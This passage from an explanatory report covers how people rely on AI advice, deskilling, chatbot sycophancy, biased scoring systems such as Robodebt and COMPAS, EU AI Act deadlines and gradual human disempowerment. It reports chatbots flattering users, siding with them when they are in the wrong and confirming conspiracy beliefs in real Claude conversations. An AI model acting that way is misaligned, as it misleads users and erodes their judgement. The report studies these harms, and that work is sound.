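Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, though stronger models often got them right. The experiments therefore show how people react to bad advice, not how often they receive it. A small payment for right answers and an equal penalty for wrong ones made people somewhat more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

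Professionals at work may behave differently from volunteers answering quizzes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical test barely distinguished the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

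### Does relying on AI make people less skilled?

The best-known evidence of lost skill, or deskilling, comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

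The study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so differences in patients or season may have affected the results. It also can't show whether doctors had lost skill or were concentrating less because they had got used to the machine's help.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used the software, and measured how many procedures found a polyp (a growth that may be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

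| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software, but neither group was significantly better or worse after it was removed, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that interval, although the Polish study had a wide interval of its own and measured a somewhat different outcome. Together, the two studies make a large and general loss of skill less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but they cover only 32 doctors and one task.

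Some lost skills matter little, such as navigating by the stars, which few drivers need to do. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check the machine or to manage when it fails. A doctor who can no longer spot adenomas alone can't do either.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 web forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

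Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with franker ones in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a quarrel. People also trusted the flattering version more and were more likely to want to use it again.

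In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Those who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. If flattery had pushed them further the way they already leaned, they should have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected.

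The two findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with frank advice. A flattering chatbot can be better than no advice, because it mentions some facts the user had missed, and still be worse than a franker one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, it drew people together less. The subject of the advice also matters, because a chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel but can have as much information about an investment as the user does.

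The effects of flattery may also build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more. This makes it less clear how flattery produced the results Cheng and colleagues found.

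Companies may have a reason to keep some flattery in their chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because it made them feel understood. But users do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and that newer models on the market were no more flattering than older ones.

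### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Experiments cannot measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, and for users handing over moral judgements or actions that ought to reflect their own values. Examples included a chatbot confirming that a user's relatives were part of a conspiracy and one writing every message in a courtship.

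Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some other users said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Many people never report back, so the true rates are probably higher. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe conversations more often than average, which is a problem for a company that trains its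 models on user approval.

### When does advice replace a person's own choice?

Personal autonomy means that people's choices come from their own values and reasoning. All advice influences choices, including advice from friends, so influence alone does not threaten autonomy. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person loses power over a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values.

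Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father. A chatbot could give her a new option by telling her about a right to unpaid leave, or help her reason by asking what she would most regret. If it declares that a good daughter would resign, it puts a value judgement in place of hers. If it ranks care homes by the commission they pay but presents the list as neutral, it steers her toward somebody else's goal without her knowledge.

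She might also be exhausted and ask the chatbot to decide. That doesn't necessarily violate her autonomy, since people reasonably defer to doctors and lawyers, and she is still choosing whom to trust. It helps to ask whether she could find out the reasons for the advice, whether she would still accept it if she knew how the company had designed the system, and whether she could easily refuse it. The hidden commission fails the second test, and a default that takes an hour on the telephone to cancel fails the third.

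Defenders of AI advice can reply that good advice gives people more choice. Someone who refuses treatment because of a false belief about its side effects is no more autonomous for having formed that belief alone. Rich people have long paid for advisers, and a chatbot gives many others something similar. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Handing trivial choices to an AI can also leave people more time for the ones they care about.

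This reply is convincing when the user can check the advice, but weaker when the advice concerns values. A chatbot that gradually changes what someone cares about also changes the standard they use to judge its advice, so their later satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good. In Anthropic's study, most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

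Advice can change a person's mind without manipulating them. Nobody can observe a person's authentic values directly, and people often discover what they value by hearing a good argument. If a woman decides to keep her job because a chatbot pointed out that her father would hate to be the reason she left, she has learned something, as she might have from a friend. The argument that AI advice undermines autonomy therefore applies more strongly to advice that hides its purpose or discourages questions than to advice that gives reasons a person can examine.

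### What experts and the public expect

In its spring 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people in the United States over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 58.3% expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, while 39% expected AI to make people worse at it. But about two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

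Some of the disagreement over decisions may come from the question, because "better" could mean better with AI's help or better without it. In the experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, which supports the experts on the first meaning. There is much less evidence on the second, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. Most of the experiments also used tasks with a right answer, but many difficult decisions, such as whether to have a child, don't have one.

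## Errors, discrimination and responsibility in assisted decisions

Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use software to score people. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore it, but a person whose score an official reads may not know the score exists. A mistake can deprive them of a loan, a job, a benefit, medical treatment or their freedom.

Harm can enter at five steps, shown here for a bank that scores loan applicants.

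| Step | What the bank chooses | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | It predicts the bank's profit, not whether the applicant will repay |
| Data | Which records to use | The records leave out rent, so reliable tenants look risky |
| Threshold | The score needed for a loan | It excludes many people who would have repaid |
| Official's response | What staff do with the score | They refuse everyone with a low score without reading the file |
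| Appeal | How an applicant can object | Nobody tells the applicant that there was a score |

### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a badly chosen target. American hospitals used a commercial program to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

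The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually need more care, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poverty, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. At the score where the hospital automatically put people forward for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

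The program did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only those two things would have found no problem.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital put forward automatically. Their share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. That simulation used patients' actual health, which no program can know in advance, so new programs that the researchers trained on the same hospital's data are a fairer guide to what a better target could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the program was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic illness.

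Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the scheme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

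The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The repair was simple, but finding the fault took records of race and later health for tens of thousands of patients, which outsiders can rarely get.

### Robodebt

Australia's government launched the scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme used a method called income averaging, which spread the total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

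Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, and averaging it over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 (an invented rule), she seems to have been overpaid $450 in each fortnight she claimed. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

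*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The responsible minister put the number of victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

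This rule repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, whereas a careless clerk might make it in a few hundred files. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier, so in practice they had to prove the government's arithmetic wrong.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding judgment, and it kept issuing debts to other people. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, the government settled a class action in 2020 and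 reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

Robodebt applied one faulty rule to everyone with irregular earnings. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal also involved discrimination by nationality. Dutch tax officials used a risk model to choose which claims to examine, and the model gave higher risk scores to parents without Dutch nationality. The officials demanded that thousands of parents repay large sums, often because of small errors in paperwork. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

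### The dispute over COMPAS

Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

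Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that the second leads to the first. Her proof uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating.
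- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating.

They are related by the formula

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

We can derive it by counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct ratings by this ratio gives the number of wrong high-risk ratings, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

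The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 1,000 people. The program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 200 | 120 |
| Chance that a high-risk rating is right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
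| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk (FPR) | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in group A. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equally reliable ratings were bound to produce some difference in error rates.

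### What the formula leaves to moral judgement

The formula implies that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect method that catches some reoffenders can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both. This applies to a judge's instinct too, so it is not a reason to prefer judges to software.

It does not prove that the difference must be as large as in the table. If the program's PPV rose to 0.8 in both groups and its FNR stayed at 0.4, the false-positive rates would fall to 15% and about 6%. Better predictions can therefore narrow the difference, but they cannot remove the conflict.

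A court could instead insist on equal error rates. If it raised group B's false-positive rate to 40% to match group A's, 280 members of group B who would not reoffend would be rated high-risk, up from 120. A high-risk rating would then be right only 39% of the time in group B, compared with 60% in group A.

The court's use of the rating partly determines which inequality is worse. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve four extra months on average, compared with 1.7 in group B. If it instead leads to help with housing or addiction, a false positive may be a benefit. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

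The base rates can also be biased. Courts know about offences that police detect, so if police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high. A program can then predict the records equally well across groups and still overstate the risk in that group, much as the hospital program predicted costs accurately but misjudged illness.

Setting the threshold for a high-risk rating is another moral choice, because data cannot settle how much of a person's liberty a court may give up for other people's safety. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly rating someone high-risk. If it does k times as much, a court that wants to minimise total harm should rate someone high-risk whenever their chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is about 28% when k is 2.6 and 6% when k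 is 15. At 6%, the court would impose the stricter treatment on a man with a 90% chance of never reoffending.

### Who is responsible for a wrong decision?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have known how it would behave and had some control over it. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do after training, and the operator often understands it even less. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

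In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

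If a welfare officer has to approve 100 of a program's decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each. After a scandal, her signature would make it look as though she had made the decisions, even though her managers gave her too little time to review them properly.

The usual reply to Matthias is that even when a machine is unpredictable, people make predictable choices in bringing it to the public. Designers choose the target and the tests, buyers choose the product, and institutions decide how much weight to give its output and how people can appeal. Anyone who releases a system they cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk. The law also holds employers liable for much of what their staff do at work, even when the employer could not have foreseen the particular mistake.

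This reply is strong for the cases described above. The results of dividing a year's income by 26 were predictable, and the health program's designers knew that it predicted costs. The reply is weaker when a system causes a new kind of harm after careful testing. A court can still make the company compensate victims, but paying compensation is different from deserving blame, and Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in those rare cases.

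Responsibility more often disappears because so many people share it. The Robodebt inquiry tried to prevent this with a sealed chapter that recommended civil and criminal investigations of individual politicians and officials. Canberra Daily reports that the government released the chapter nearly two and a half years later, when all the investigations were complete.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

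Many governments respond to these risks by requiring a person to review the machine's output. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people usually can't do the job the policies give them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The requirement can then do harm by letting an agency defend a doubtful program on the grounds that an official always makes the final decision, and by letting the vendor blame that official if something goes wrong.

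Green would require an agency to justify using a program at all, and to provide evidence that its form of human review works, before adopting it. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. For the hospital program, a test of human review might have compared the patients doctors chose with the sickest patients, and shown how little the doctors' review changed.

One objection to Green's proposal is that human review sometimes helps, especially when reviewers have information the program lacks. A caseworker may know that a claimant was in hospital when she missed an appointment. The proposal allows for this, since the agency could present evidence that review helps. A more practical objection is that small agencies may not be able to afford proper trials. They could share results with others that use the same program, though a trial in one office may not predict what happens in a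 busier one.

His argument is most convincing when an agency adopts a program only because a person will check it. If the program would be too unreliable to use alone, its safety depends entirely on the reviewer, and the agency should know how many errors the reviewer catches before relying on the review.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, has the most detailed rules for these systems. It classes some uses as "high-risk", including employment decisions, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a bank buys a credit-scoring program from a software company, the company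 is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which include monitoring the system, keeping logs for at least six months and informing people when AI assists a decision about them. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* also requires human overseers to have support and "the necessary competence, training and authority". A bank could meet that requirement without measuring how many errors its overseers catch, so the requirement only partly answers Green.

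Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
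| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards and on countries that had not set up their regulators in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

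Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and postponing them leaves them unchanged. People who apply for jobs or loans have the opposite complaint, because they must wait 16 more months for the protection.

A system already lawfully on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Older systems for public authorities, however, must comply in 2030 even if nobody changes them.

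The Act might not have covered Robodebt. It defines AI as a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a program that only spreads income evenly over a year probably does not infer in that sense. Australia's inquiry recommended a framework for automation in general, which, according to The Standard, would give people affected by automated government decisions a clear path to review.

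### Do explanations and appeals work?

Under the AI Act, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them that they consider harmful. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) reports that the Commission's first proposal for the Act contained no individual rights of this kind.

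artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the postponement moved only three sections of the Act. The right to an explanation is in none of them, so it has applied on paper since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could plausibly refuse a request until then. In the meantime, EU data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

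BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they have no idea how it came about. Robodebt supports this. If the government had told the woman in the example that it had spread her salary evenly over the year, she could have seen the mistake at once. An explanation is most useful for errors like this one, where the person affected knows a fact that the system lacks.

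Explanations are much less useful against discrimination. The hospital could have truthfully told a Black patient that he missed out because the program predicted his care would cost less than other patients'. He could not have known that white patients with the same score were healthier. Only a comparison of many patients could reveal that, so detecting discrimination requires audits as well as explanations. The July 2026 amendments make such audits easier by letting more organisations, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. For many of them, including deployers, the new provision creates no obligation to carry out these checks.

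Explanations do not reliably help officials either. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Appeals can correct errors, but few people use them. The health-policy organisation KFF examined Medicare Advantage, private insurance for older and disabled Americans that often requires the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those, so appeals changed the outcome of roughly one refusal in ten. Software was not involved in every refusal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so unchallenged refusals may have contained a smaller share of mistakes. Even so, an insurer that counted only appeals would greatly underestimate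 its errors.

A successful appeal may also correct only one case, as the tribunal rulings on Robodebt did. The class action and the decision to cancel every averaged debt helped people who had never complained. An appeals body could help some such people earlier if it had to publish its rulings and the agency had to recheck every similar case after losing one.

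## Whether ordinary AI could erode human influence without superintelligence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose much of their influence over society even if no AI system were superintelligent or hostile, and that the loss could become permanent. This could happen if enough institutions came to depend on AI. A welfare office, for example, could correct every wrong decision its AI software makes and still become unable to work without it.

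### The argument step by step

- Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, consent and participation.
- AI reduces that dependence by offering cheaper or better substitutes.
- Competition rewards organisations that hand more over to AI.
- Each handover can be reasonable for whoever makes it.
- Together, the handovers cause a loss of influence that may be hard to reverse.

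The first premise is the least familiar. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also influence them because institutions need people. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to run schools and avoid provoking mass disobedience, whoever wins elections. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needed its people to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

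Competition discourages companies from limiting their use of AI, because a company whose staff check every AI decision may lose customers to a faster rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI determines how fast business moves, companies need still more AI to keep up. Employers may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, leaving them dependent on AI before it can do that work.

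In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

### How the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another

| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | Possible effect on the other two |
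|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce goods and spend their wages on them | Companies make profits with few workers | Companies have more money to influence laws and opinion |
| State | It relies on taxpayers, officials, soldiers and public cooperation | It taxes AI profits and automates offices and policing | It can ignore workers' demands and control more of what citizens read |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and tend to die out if they ruin the communities that hold them | AI writes, selects and spreads ideas | Voters and customers accept more delegation to AI |

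Kulveit and colleagues point out that one system can corrupt another, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. So a healthy state might not correct a failing economy, because the economy could corrupt the state.

A remedy in one system can also increase people's dependence on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households could still buy food, but they would rely more on the government. Because the government would no longer need their taxes, they would also lose one source of leverage over it.

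### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

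Her example is set in 2040. Fake media has ruined public debate, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments cannot organise a joint response because trust has already collapsed.

Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it can happen without a collapse. Society could keep getting richer and safer while people's influence declined, so the problem would be harder to notice. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share data on how harms combine. That would help predict a collapse, but it could miss a smooth transfer of decisions to AI.

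Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection makes a worldwide disaster more plausible, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent, because it also lets less affected regions send help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to disempowerment, counting the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

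### Which parts of the argument need general AI

States and companies would stop needing most people only if AI could do most jobs. As long as people can move to work that AI does badly, employers need them and workers can still put pressure on employers by striking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly starts its model of gradual disempowerment from AI with general capabilities. Such AI would only have to match competent workers at a lower cost, which does not require superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

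AI much simpler than superintelligence could make an institution dependent on it. Staff can forget how to do a task that basic software performs, and a narrow program can determine which complaints reach a city council. GO-Science lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, fake media and surveillance require only limited systems, but mass unemployment follows from AI that maintains itself and does creative work.

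### A city with four separate systems

Suppose a city buys four AI systems over several years. One assesses benefit claims, one ranks job applicants, one suggests where police should patrol, and one summarises residents' comments for the council. An official approves each system's output. The early results are good, with benefit claims taking two days instead of three weeks.

At the start, the city has 60 caseworkers who can assess a claim by hand, and it would need 45 to run the service without the software. Each year 10% of those with the skill leave, and their replacements learn only to approve the software's decisions. Without anyone deciding to give up the manual service, the number who can do the work by hand falls below 45 in the third year, to 21 after ten years and to 7 after twenty.

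The systems also affect one another. The hiring program learns from managers' ratings, which favour people who clear cases quickly, so it selects applicants who are less likely to question the benefits program. The consultation program files complaints about benefit rules under "website problems", so councillors never learn that residents object to the rules. When the supplier doubles its price, officials no longer know enough to judge a rival product or work without the software.

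Something similar happened on a small scale at a Finnish IT company. For over a decade, its software automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment, but in 2015 the company switched to a system that did not. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which drew on interviews with 16 people, found that accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex manual work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), apparently about the same company, adds that workers and managers may not notice such a loss while the software is running.

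Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the automation highly beneficial. He may be right, because ten years of savings could be worth a difficult period of relearning. One company's experience with one accounting process is also weak evidence about whole governments.

*AI Debris* (2026) also argues that removing a system does not restore the human ability it replaced. In the city, if each remaining expert could train one newcomer a year, 21 experts would become 42 in one year and 84 in two, while 7 would need three years to pass 45. Recovery is possible as long as somebody remembers how to do the work, but people who need their benefits to pay rent cannot wait two years. The city could hire experienced caseworkers from its neighbours, but if they had all bought the same software, they might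 have lost their experts too.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against changes they dislike. The city's residents could elect a council that promised to rebuild the benefits office, or a court could order the city to justify its decisions. A union could bargain for regular practice at manual work, and a rival company could sell software that was easier to replace.

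Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and states that gain from AI will use their growing power to weaken such resistance. This is most plausible for strikes, which lose their force once an employer can manage without the strikers. A court's authority, however, does not depend on whether the person who sues is economically useful. Courts helped end Robodebt, though only after four years.

A British experiment suggests that voters would object to government dependence on AI if they knew about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had about 1,200 people read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of AI's benefits raised trust in government by half a point compared with descriptions of human officials, but also made people feel less in control. When the text added that the government could become too dependent on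 AI and lose human expertise, 81.6% felt a lack of control, versus 45.4% for human officials. Depending on which risk the text described, 66% to 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success" because early gains in efficiency can hide the long-term harms. Their participants learned about the dependence by reading a paragraph, but residents of the imaginary city would see only faster payments and might not discover the dependence until the city tried to change suppliers.

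### Does past automation show that people keep control?

Two centuries of automation did not generally take political control away from people, and many countries became democracies as they industrialised. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is because earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to do others. Labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If their explanation is right, the historical record is reassuring about bounded AI but provides little evidence about AI that could do nearly every job.

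Rentier states are a closer comparison, but not all of them support the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. Votes and laws can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage, at least while most other citizens still have some.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

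*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that people would still own companies, land and shares after their wages disappeared. These owners would receive the income from AI and could use AI to invest it. On this view, the more likely result is that a small group becomes extremely powerful. The author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its users intend, are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

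This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but the argument still works for most people, including anyone who owns no shares. Ownership may not protect today's owners indefinitely either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

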